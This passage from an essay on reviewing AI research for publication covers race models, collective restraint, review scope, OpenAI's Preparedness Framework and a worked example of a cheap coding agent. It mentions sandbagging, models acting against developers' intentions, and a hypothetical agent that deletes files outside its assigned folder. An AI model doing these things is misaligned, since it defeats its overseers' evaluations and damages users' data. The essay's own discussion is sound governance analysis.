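| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.3 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% |
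| 0.6 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 85% |

Sharing could also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust by sharing technologies or discoveries, among other ways such as joint projects and common aims. If publication halved the lead but also reduced enmity from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of disaster would stay at 50%. An ordinary paper seems unlikely to reduce enmity that much, because a hostile rival can read it without offering anything in return.

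Publication can also bring new teams into the race. If all teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.6, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is about 72% with two teams and 86% with five.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model measures the lead against the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution, and nobody can look up that figure for a real company. The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, that the better performer always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

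The assumption that teams know each other's capabilities is especially important. If two teams know only their own, each sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a capability of 0.8 and an enmity (e) of 0.6 would choose a safety level of 0.5. If a paper raised the laggard's capability from 0.5 to 0.65 without changing anyone's expectations, the leader would choose the same safety level. In this version of the model, publishing a method is less of a problem than publishing a demonstration that shows how close the rivals are.

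### What later models change

Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model more realistic by allowing for luck. Their model includes a number called decisiveness, which measures how reliably the better performer wins. At a decisiveness of 1, a team with a performance lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning. That chance rises to 65% at a decisiveness of 6 and 88% at 20. The d/e formula holds only when the better performer always wins.

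Risk is usually lower when luck matters more, since a team gains little by cutting corners. Luck also changes the effect of openness about capabilities. In one example with high enmity, openness is riskier than secrecy above a decisiveness of about 6 and safer below it. When teams can see that they are far apart, the team behind may give up instead of gambling. This suggests that openness is less dangerous in a new field, where nobody knows what will work, than in the last stages of a well-understood race.

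*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a choice between racing and a moratorium. Its standard case sets the safety of a racing country at 0.85, compared with 1 for a country that pauses. If two equally capable countries face a technological uncertainty of 0.5, racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to only 57%. If uncertainty is 0.1, racing raises it to 82%. Research that reveals which technical route works could therefore make racing more attractive, even if it helps both countries equally.

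Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too, because each side benefits less from its own care. This version fits AI better in one respect, because the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 happened during tests, before anyone had won the race.

Risk can fall when a country that is behind in a technology catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries deciding when to use a technology they don't yet fully understand. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it may use a risky version while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, it uses the risky technology only after catching up. To predict whether publishing research that helps the laggard would reduce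 the risk, a reviewer would need to know which country is behind, how far behind it is and how hostile the two are.

The same uncertainty applies to publishing safety research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) describes a "safety tax", where safety becomes more expensive as performance rises. In its model, if the tax parameter is 0.5, doubling performance reduces the safety that the same spending buys by about 29%. A published method that lowered this tax would let everyone be safer while giving up less speed. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns of risk compensation, in which safer technology encourages countries to use more powerful versions, cancelling some or all of the gain. There is still a good case for publishing most safety methods, because withholding them makes precautions more expensive for every developer.

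These models are most useful to a review for identifying the facts on which the answer depends. They do not test how companies or governments behave. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. That is a plausible prediction about people under pressure, but nobody has observed officials making that decision.

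### One paper or the whole field

A reviewer also has to decide how much research to assess at once. Partnership on AI advises authors to concentrate on the marginal contribution of their own paper. Any paper that makes facial recognition more accurate could help governments use it for surveillance, and if every such paper describes that risk at length, the descriptions will become generic. The Partnership suggests that researchers cite an earlier discussion when their advance is incremental and save longer reflection for larger advances.

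Judging each paper by its own contribution works well for harms that grow in proportion to each contribution, but badly when many small contributions add up to something no author would have dared to release alone. Suppose it costs $1 million to build some capability, and 50 papers each cut the remaining cost by 5%. Together they cut it by 92%, to about $77,000, yet each author can truthfully say that their paper was incremental.

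Suppose also that a large group of new users can afford the capability once it costs less than $100,000. After 44 papers the cost is about $105,000, and the 45th brings it just below $100,000. The 45th paper has contributed no more than the others, so it would be unfair to blame its authors alone. The Partnership acknowledges in a footnote that a small advance can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and leaves such cases to a separate review panel. The panel would notice such a case only if somebody had kept count of the earlier papers.

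The example is artificial because improvements often overlap, so two methods that each save 5% may together save less than the example assumes. But large reductions do happen. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by 92% in about two and a half years.

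Shevlane and Dafoe judge a publication decision by whether researchers would want it "rolled out across the whole field", so a paper can't be excused on the grounds that it adds little to existing work. They wrote this about misuse, but the reasoning applies even more to structural effects, which almost always come from many people's decisions.

It is hard to decide how much research the rule should cover. Withholding all research that makes AI cheaper would block an enormous amount of useful work, while withholding only papers identical to the one under review would change nothing. A sensible rule would fall between the two, such as withholding code that makes one well-defined dangerous capability much cheaper. Reviewers also need to remember that others won't necessarily follow the rule they imagine.

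A conference or funder that sets a rule for a research area should ask the field-wide question, while an author deciding what to write about one paper can start with its marginal contribution. Someone then has to connect the two tests, for example by recording each year how far the cost of a worrying capability has fallen. An individual reviewer sees too few papers to do this.

### Whether one withheld paper makes a difference

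One objection is that withholding a single paper leaves structural conditions unchanged, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural causes implies. If rivals will publish the same result next month, a team that holds back loses the credit without protecting anyone.

To gauge how strong the objection is, suppose five teams have reached the same risky result, and each team that does not withhold it has a 20% chance of publishing in any quarter.

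| Teams that withhold the result | Average wait until someone publishes |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months |
| One | 5.1 months |
| Two | 6.1 months |
| Three | 8.3 months |
| Four | 15 months |
| All five | No publication |

The first team to withhold its research gains everyone less than three weeks, so the objection is right about that team. But it doesn't count against a collective rule, because four teams that follow one gain more than ten months. How useful the time is also depends on what people need to do with it. Three weeks may be enough to warn a few companies, but ten months might not be enough to change a country's labour policy.

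In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to keep certain results on nuclear fission to themselves, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, and Szilard's colleagues in America then published too. In 1940 American physicists and journal editors organised a committee to screen papers, and this collective arrangement worked much better. But the secrecy also drew attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

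Emery-Xu and colleagues link this change to decisiveness. Scientists published freely while nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible, and American scientists began to conceal results as success seemed closer. That interpretation fits their model, but the war explains the change equally well.

One withheld result may have mattered by itself. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from their own graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians dispute how much this slowed the German project, which had other problems. The case still suggests that withholding a single paper can matter when the paper would correct a rival's mistake, though reviewers will rarely know that a rival has made one.

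According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, collective rules require participants to define the problem in roughly the same way and agree on where to draw lines. Participants also need the technical means to monitor those lines and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, show that even rivals sometimes manage this.

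A leader could also offer knowledge in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model an agreement in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The laggard can still resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to honour the deal. When the rewards for winning are high, the agreement works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader that has already published everything has little left to offer, so unrestricted publication could remove one way of ending a race.

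### The call to pace the frontier

In 2026 leading figures in AI began to argue publicly for collective restraint. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated July, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the speed of the most advanced AI projects. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

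The letter and Amodei's proposal concern how fast companies develop AI, not what researchers publish. They are still relevant to the objection because they show that competitors may want restraint but be unwilling to risk it alone. The signatories asked for tools before demanding a particular speed, which makes sense because monitoring is one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions.

Governments and companies have not yet gone this far. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that would lose a great deal by slowing down can leave without a legal penalty. Such an accord may still help if auditors give competitors a reason to trust each other.

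*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race. Both face a risk of disaster once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what is safe. If they are tied and only slightly above the safe level, both pause, but if they are far above it, both race. One likely reason is that each further step in the model adds no more risk than the one before, so firms already in great danger have less to lose by continuing. On this reasoning, it is better to agree on limits early.

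*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Drew Fudenberg and Koh, in which two competing firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals can increase risk. The results probably differ because the games differ in length. A team that chooses only once is tempted to cut corners if it knows a rival is close, whereas firms that interact repeatedly need to see that their rival is still keeping to the agreed speed.

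A rule about publication would be easier to monitor than a limit on development, because published papers are visible to everyone. It would be harder to organise, because thousands of researchers publish but only a few companies train the largest models. A breach also could not be undone. Publication could also undermine a limit on development. If several leading companies agreed to slow down while published methods helped others catch up, those companies would come under growing pressure to abandon the agreement.

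### The view that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are sceptical of much of this reasoning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from getting organisations to use those products. They expect the last step to take decades in many fields. It took decades with electricity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before electric motors paid off. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a paper that speeds up invention will have little effect on jobs in the near term, and governments will have time to respond.

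Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition generally leads to disaster. They argue that races to the bottom on safety tend to be specific to particular industries, where regulators can deal with them, and that in self-driving cars the more careful companies did better. They oppose trying to stop the spread of AI knowledge, which they consider infeasible because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also argue that concentrating AI in a few companies would create single points of failure, and they prefer to make society more resilient.

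Their argument is strong against withholding general research to protect jobs, because many steps separate publication from harm and many institutions can act along the way. It is weaker where a few early users could do serious damage, because slow adoption by hospitals or schools does not slow a military or a frontier laboratory. If AI caused the fall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, that also suggests some effects arrive before most organisations have changed how they work.

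Zwetsloot and Dafoe agree that domestic regulation can correct bad incentives, but point out that no comparable authority governs relations between states. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so a reviewer can't use their essay to dismiss the risk that AI could lead to a first strike.

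## Setting the scope of a review and deciding a case

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that industry regulators can handle many of the pressures that new technology creates. If so, publication reviewers can leave some harms to others. Whoever sets up a review should decide which harms to leave out before the first paper arrives. Otherwise the panel will be tempted to adjust its scope to reach the answer it wants.

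### Four possible scopes

The narrowest option is to consider only misuse. Reviewers can then ask specific questions about attackers, delay few papers, and concentrate on people who will ignore every warning in a paper. But they will approve a tool that even careful users can't run safely, and they have no reason to object to one whose users knowingly accept harm to others as a side effect.

A panel can add accident risk to its review with moderate extra work, much of it testing that a good team does anyway. Authors often know the faults in their work before anyone else, and can fix them most easily before release. This scope still leaves out harm from a technology that works as intended and that people use sensibly, such as a fall in hiring or a state's fear for its nuclear deterrent.

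The moral case for giving all risks equal standing is strong. A war is just as terrible when nobody misused the technology that led to it, and a panel that is not allowed to consider war will approve the research by default. This scope omits no risk, but it requires reviewers to compare a measured failure rate with a guess about the labour market. If they discount each harm for uncertainty, they will usually reach the same decision as a panel with a narrower scope and take longer to do it.

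Under a divided scope, the panel decides single papers on misuse and accident risk, and refers structural effects to a body that can act for many researchers or companies at once, such as a funder, a group of conferences or a government institute. That body can notice when many small advances add up, and it can set a rule that binds competitors equally. Companies have reasons to want such rules too. RBC-Ukraine reported that in November 2026 OpenAI called on leading developers to adopt common safety thresholds, partly so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage.

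This scope is weak because a referral achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. The US government set up its biosecurity board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, and Partnership on AI hoped AI researchers would create such a body without waiting for a similar shock. A divided scope can also miss the rare paper that has a large structural effect on its own. The panel therefore needs the power to hold such a paper for a short, fixed time while the other body considers it.

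### Tests for including a risk

Before adding a kind of risk to its scope, a panel can ask whether reviewers can foresee the harm and whether withholding the work would change it. It can also ask whether another measure would work better and whether people could reverse the harm.

Even misuse is hard to predict. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* argues that there is too little data to assess the risks and benefits of single biology experiments convincingly, because so many other factors affect the outcome. A panel can check its predictions by having two reviewers separately write down whom the work could harm and how. If their accounts have nothing in common, the panel is probably guessing.

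Withholding research reduces a harm when it keeps the work from people who could not have produced it themselves, or when it gives someone time to act, such as a team repairing a fault.

Measures other than restricting publication often act at a different stage of misuse. Anderljung and Hazell divide a misuse into acquiring the capability, causing harm with it, and what happens afterwards. For example, export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals, not information about how toxic they are. People running a propaganda campaign need social media accounts that look real, so a platform can hinder them by checking identities or charging a small fee. Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on algorithmic ideas to be blunter than these measures, though sometimes justified.

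*Dual-use decision making* similarly treats the decision at publication as only one of several that society could make about research in general. Funders can act earlier. According to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, grant reviewers mostly consider a project's direct financial costs and not the risks to the public. If a funder charged the project for the expected cost of those risks, researchers would have a reason to choose a safer design from the start. But the funder would need a credible estimate of that cost, and nobody has one for a general method of training AI.

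There is less need to hold back research to prevent a harm that people can notice and repair. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup and refund a wrongly charged customer, but it can't undo a death.

The table applies the tests to typical cases.

| Kind of risk | Can reviewers foresee it? | Would withholding change it? | Is another instrument better? | Can people reverse the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
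| Misuse | Often, if the work has an obvious harmful use | Yes, for people who could use the work but not recreate it | Sometimes, such as control of materials | Financial losses sometimes, injuries rarely |
| Incautious use | Yes, if they know the likely users | Somewhat, if the team adds safeguards meanwhile | Often, such as professional rules | It depends on the use |
| Unsafe defects | Yes, if tests expose them | Yes, if the team repairs them meanwhile | Partly, such as product liability | It depends on the use |
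| Unemployment | Mainly for a tool aimed at one occupation | Mostly the timing | Yes, labour and tax policy | Partly and slowly |
| Military instability | Rarely | Rarely, for a single paper | Yes, arms control, if states agree to it | Not if it leads to war |

Unsafe defects do surprisingly well on the tests, given how few rules on safeguards mention them. Military instability does badly on the tests of what a panel can achieve, but the harm could be so hard to reverse that somebody should still watch for it. This is the main argument for dividing the scope rather than dropping structural effects.

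### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which dangerous capabilities to measure before it releases a model. OpenAI wrote it for models, but its five criteria are among the most explicit that any AI developer has published. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if its risk meets all five.

| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | Nearest test above |
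|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Foresight |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm | Foresight, in a stricter form |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None |
| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of about 2021 | Whether withholding would change it |
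| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Reversibility |

In 2025, three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so later versions may differ.

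The severity criterion excludes most accidents. An agent that wipes a small firm's records falls far short of it, and so does a biased hiring program. OpenAI says it set the criterion high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its wider safety work covers lesser harms. This makes sense for a company with other safety teams, but a conference panel that adopted the same criterion would have nobody to deal with the lesser harms.

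For severe risks, the framework mainly covers harm from malicious users and from models that act against their developers' intentions. This includes misuse and one important kind of defect, but the framework has no separate category for incautious use.

Unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it develops gradually and governments can respond, so it would probably fail the last criterion. A nuclear war would be severe and irreversible, but it would fail the measurability criterion because no test of a model measures how close two states are to fighting. That criterion can therefore exclude a risk because people understand it poorly, even if it is not especially unlikely.

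OpenAI partly makes up for this with five "Research Categories", capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria but that it continues to study. They include sandbagging (performing differently in a test than in real use), but none concerns employment. A publication panel could keep a similar watch list.

The framework does cover one risk that is close to structural. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because faster AI research could produce new dangers more quickly than its oversight could deal with them, even if nobody misuses anything. OpenAI could include this risk because it can measure how much a model speeds up research, which suggests that structural effects become easier to review once someone finds a good indicator.

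An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in 2025, saying that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations. This reasoning applies the test of whether another instrument would handle the risk better, although OpenAI does not list that test among its five criteria. Naming another instrument doesn't show that it works, though. Persuasion may also be harder to reverse than it appears, since people who have changed their minds may not think anything needs correcting.

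New laws have since led OpenAI to cover part of this risk again. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union. This document covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's "net new" criterion is worth copying because its baseline is fixed at 2021. Reviewers who compare each release with last month's tools will find that every one adds little. The criterion also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a much lower cost.

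Another clause, by contrast, lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The clause better reflects how little one company can achieve alone than the field-wide rule that Shevlane and Dafoe favour does. But if every developer adopted it, all of them could end up only slightly more careful than the most careless one.

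### A coding agent at a tenth of the usual cost

An example shows how much the choice of scope matters. Suppose a university team has trained an agent that finds and fixes bugs in software. It works about as well as commercial agents but costs $1 per task instead of $10. The team wants to publish the model's weights, the training code, and a paper explaining the method.

The agent refuses to help with attacks, but anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. In one of 500 test tasks, it deleted files outside the folder where it was supposed to work.

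A panel that considers only misuse starts with the attackers. Someone with $1,000 could previously pay for 100 attempts to break into computers, and now could pay for 1,000. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.5 to 5. Defenders get the same discount, but they also have to write fixes and persuade people to install them. The model weights are the greatest danger, because nobody can supervise a downloaded copy.

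The panel withholds the weights and asks the team to offer the agent through a monitored service. Maintainers of widely used software may use it at once, and everyone else after three months. The paper and training code come out immediately, because repeating the training would cost $500,000. Few criminals would spend that much, and those who could afford it could probably hire someone to write the code.

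A panel that also considers accidents notices the deleted files. If users run a million tasks a month, the agent will delete files outside its folder about 2,000 times. If the low price encourages ten times as much use, there will be 20,000 such deletions a month, even though the failure rate is the same. If the team can build a lock that keeps the agent in its folder and reduces the rate to one in 50,000, the number at that higher level of use will fall to 200 a month.

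This panel therefore opens the service to the public only after the lock has passed its tests, even if that takes longer than three months. It lets software maintainers start at once, working on copies of their files, because a rich attacker could already be rebuilding the agent from the paper. The panel also requires the team to describe the fault in the paper and include the lock in the code, since anyone who rebuilt the agent without the lock would probably repeat the fault.

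If all risks count equally, reviewers disagree most about the paper itself. Other developers could apply the method to stronger models. Companies might then hire fewer junior programmers, and some developers might catch up with a leader that would otherwise have had time for precautions. One reviewer wants to delay the paper for a year. Another replies that other developers would use the method to cut their prices. If their customers run a million tasks a month, the delay could cost those customers $108 million, or less if they switch to the team's service.

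The panel has no comparable figure for lost jobs or reduced caution, so its decision will probably depend on who argues best. If another laboratory finds the method after six months, the delay does half as much good and half as much harm, which doesn't help the reviewers choose.

A divided panel makes the same decisions as the panel on misuse and accidents. It also sends a short note to the body responsible for structural effects, reporting that the cost of a task has fallen from $10 to $1 and that the method is general. That body can compare the note with others, warn the labour ministry, or propose that leading laboratories all delay such methods for six months. If the laboratories have already agreed to that rule, the panel delays the paper for six months.

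| Scope | Paper | Training code | Weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | Now | Now | Withheld | Maintainers now, everyone after three months |
| Misuse and accident risk | Now, describing the fault | Now, with the lock | Withheld | Maintainers now, on copies of their files; everyone after three months and a passed test |
| All risks with equal standing | Now or after up to a year | Same as the paper | Withheld | Same as above |
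| Divided scope | Now, unless a common rule requires delay | Same as the paper, with the lock | Withheld | Same as above |

All four panels withhold the weights, but a misuse-only panel that took existing tools into account might release them if anyone could already download a similar agent that cost about as much to run. A panel that considered accidents would still wait for the lock.

OpenAI's criteria might not cover this agent, because finding ordinary faults falls far short of causing severe harm. They would apply if the agent could carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets without help, which is one of the abilities OpenAI rates as "High" in cybersecurity.

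### What withholding costs

A panel that only lists harms will withhold too much. Publishing has general benefits that Shevlane and Dafoe set aside, including economic growth, scientific progress, closer ties between scientists in different countries and more civilian control over science. In the invented case, a charity that can't afford $10 a task also loses something if the team withholds the method. Partnership on AI adds that much of today's useful technology came from fundamental research with no obvious application. People doing such research can describe its possible harms more easily than benefits that nobody has thought of yet.

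Withholding also means fewer outsiders look for faults. A developer can replace some of this scrutiny by inviting outside evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The evaluators may see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will publish what it finds.

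This access is deeper than anyone gets by downloading weights. But the four organisations depend on OpenAI's permission, and they can't try as many things as thousands of independent researchers would. A company with dangerous models and plenty of staff could reasonably offer this access instead of releasing weights.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a third drawback, tighter competition, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that openness in AI is mostly beneficial in the short and medium term, because ideas spread faster and more people can use them. In the long term, openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, but it also tightens competition, which leaves a leading developer less room for precautions. Bostrom considered openness about safety methods more clearly desirable than openness about code or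 capabilities.

Withholding may therefore give the leader both more time and more power, and a panel that counts either effect should count both. His argument is theoretical and predates today's language models, so we can't tell from it which effect is larger. In the invented case, withholding the weights does little to concentrate power, because the public can still use the agent and other laboratories can study the method. Withholding the paper, however, would protect the few large companies whose customers already pay $10 a task.

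### Structured access

The hosted service in the example is a form of structured access, which lets chosen people use a technology under conditions without giving them the technology itself. Anderljung and Hazell describe restrictions on what people may do, such as filters that block certain requests, and on who may do it, such as checks against lists of known scammers. Reviewers who can impose such conditions have a third option besides publishing and withholding.

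The public can benefit from a model that few people are allowed to use, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all rated highly severe by Mozilla, its maker. Mozilla has begun to release fixes, which will protect people who never use the model. OpenAI also said that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, so a leak could do serious damage.

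Choosing the users is the difficult part. During the 2012 dispute over research on H5N1 bird flu, some people proposed letting only "responsible scientists" see the details withheld from a paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research* questions who would decide which scientists are responsible, and whether the decision would depend on credentials, earlier research or a criminal record. A panel that accepts only people from well-known institutions will exclude many volunteers who maintain important software. The panel should publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal.

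Structured access suits trained models much better than ideas, because the owner of a hosted model can cut off a user who breaks the rules, whereas anyone who has read a paper can keep using its ideas.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Companies also withhold research to protect their profits, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. Partnership on AI noticed this problem in 2021, and two reports from 2025 show why it matters.

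In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said the company was especially reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use or results that made its Gemini model look bad. One person said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

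A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected firm time to fix the flaws. The person also said that the new rules spared researchers from working on papers the company would never approve, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company, had told colleagues that his team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world. A spokesperson said the economic team did rigorous work, including on where disruption might arise.

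Both reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, and neither shows that a company disguised a commercial decision as a safety decision. DeepMind's embargo was apparently openly about competition. But a broad scope would make such a disguise easy, because "this method would speed up the race" and "this method would help our rivals" can be the same objection to the same paper. A company could also suppress a study of job losses because it might alarm the public, which would hide evidence that others need to assess structural effects.

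A narrower scope offers some protection, because a company that claims to fear misuse has to name a plausible attacker. Under any scope, the panel can require a written reason that identifies the harm, the part of the work that causes it, and a date to reconsider the decision. A company that wants to protect a trade secret can record that as a commercial reason. Partnership on AI also suggested that authors disclose any changes their company made to the paper, although it didn't know how anyone would enforce this.

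### How reviews go wrong

Reviews often turn into paperwork. Partnership on AI warned that researchers will resent rules that burden them more than they are likely to benefit society, and that researchers can satisfy superficial rules without thinking about the risks. Two signs of this are that the same sentences appear in many authors' forms and that the panel has assessed 200 papers and changed nothing about any of them. The lack of changes could also mean the authors are careful, so the organisers should occasionally slip in a test paper with a known danger to see whether anyone objects.

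A growing workload makes this problem worse. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of generating raw scientific ideas to approach zero as AI takes over more research. A panel that spends equal time on every submission would then have less time for each. It would do better to sort papers quickly and spend most of its time on the few that could do serious harm.

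Authors may also conceal risks if honesty leads to rejection. The Partnership feared that companies would discuss minor problems to distract from those in their main business, and that authors would play down their contribution to avoid scrutiny. Reviewers can catch authors playing down their work by checking whether a breakthrough claimed in the abstract becomes a small improvement on the review form.

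False security is harder to notice because everyone involved is satisfied. Suppose 100 dangerous papers come out each year, and careful users prevent harm from half of them. A new review stops 30, but users trust its approval and drop their own checks. The other 70 papers now all cause harm, up from 50 before the review. The panel would not discover this if it neither reopened approved cases nor kept a record of what happened to the work it approved.

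Publishing a list of risks can also give attackers ideas. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* describes researchers at an American drug company who were invited to speak about misuse of their AI models. They had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, but it had never occurred to them that someone could use the models to design weapons. If experts can miss such a danger, reviewers are right to ask about it. To keep the answers from helping attackers, Partnership on AI suggests giving reviewers the full discussion and removing the sensitive parts before publication. Reviewers should look especially for details that would help an attacker more than a defender, such as which of several approaches worked best.

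### Who should decide

Some scientists would rather leave these questions entirely to others. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, examined the view that scientists may make scientific decisions without judging how people will use the results. He found that a division of moral labour could justify only a very weak version of this view. Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, reject the claim that the benefits of science excuse scientists from thinking about misuse, because those benefits do not always outweigh the risks.

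Lev and Keren don't think scientists should carry the whole responsibility. The precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, gives scientists little guidance on what to do. If scientists instead weigh the risks against the benefits, their biases and gaps in their knowledge make mistakes likely. Lev and Keren therefore propose dividing the work between scientists and others who can produce a more complete and less biased assessment.

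For AI research, responsibilities could be divided fairly simply. The authors would describe what their work does, how it fails and what resources it would take to repeat. People with no stake in the publication would then choose the form of release, advised by someone who knows the likely attackers or users. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) argues that researchers, funders and governments each influence a different stage and that none has full control. This also supports making a separate body responsible for structural effects.

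A group also has a statistical advantage over a lone author. The unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper, arises when several people can each take an action alone and the most optimistic one goes ahead. According to *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, dual-use research is particularly prone to it. Suppose five teams have the same dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will publish it is 41%, and with ten teams it is 65%.

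The same arithmetic applies to a panel on which any member can block a paper. If each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous, the panel will block it 41% of the time. If blocking a paper takes a majority, this falls to less than 1%. The advantage of a majority rule shrinks if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they all trained in the same field or have read only the authors' account. It helps to choose reviewers from different fields and have them write down their opinions before they talk.

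A majority vote within one panel does not bind the other four teams. The authors could contact those teams and agree on a common decision, but this may reveal the result to teams that have not yet reached it. If the authors know who already has the result, a private conversation is probably worth the risk. Otherwise, a trusted intermediary, such as a funder that supports several of the teams, can ask without revealing the details.

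Authors should be able to appeal to people who did not take part in the original decision. Until the appeal is over, the disputed part has to stay unpublished, because releasing it would make the appeal pointless.
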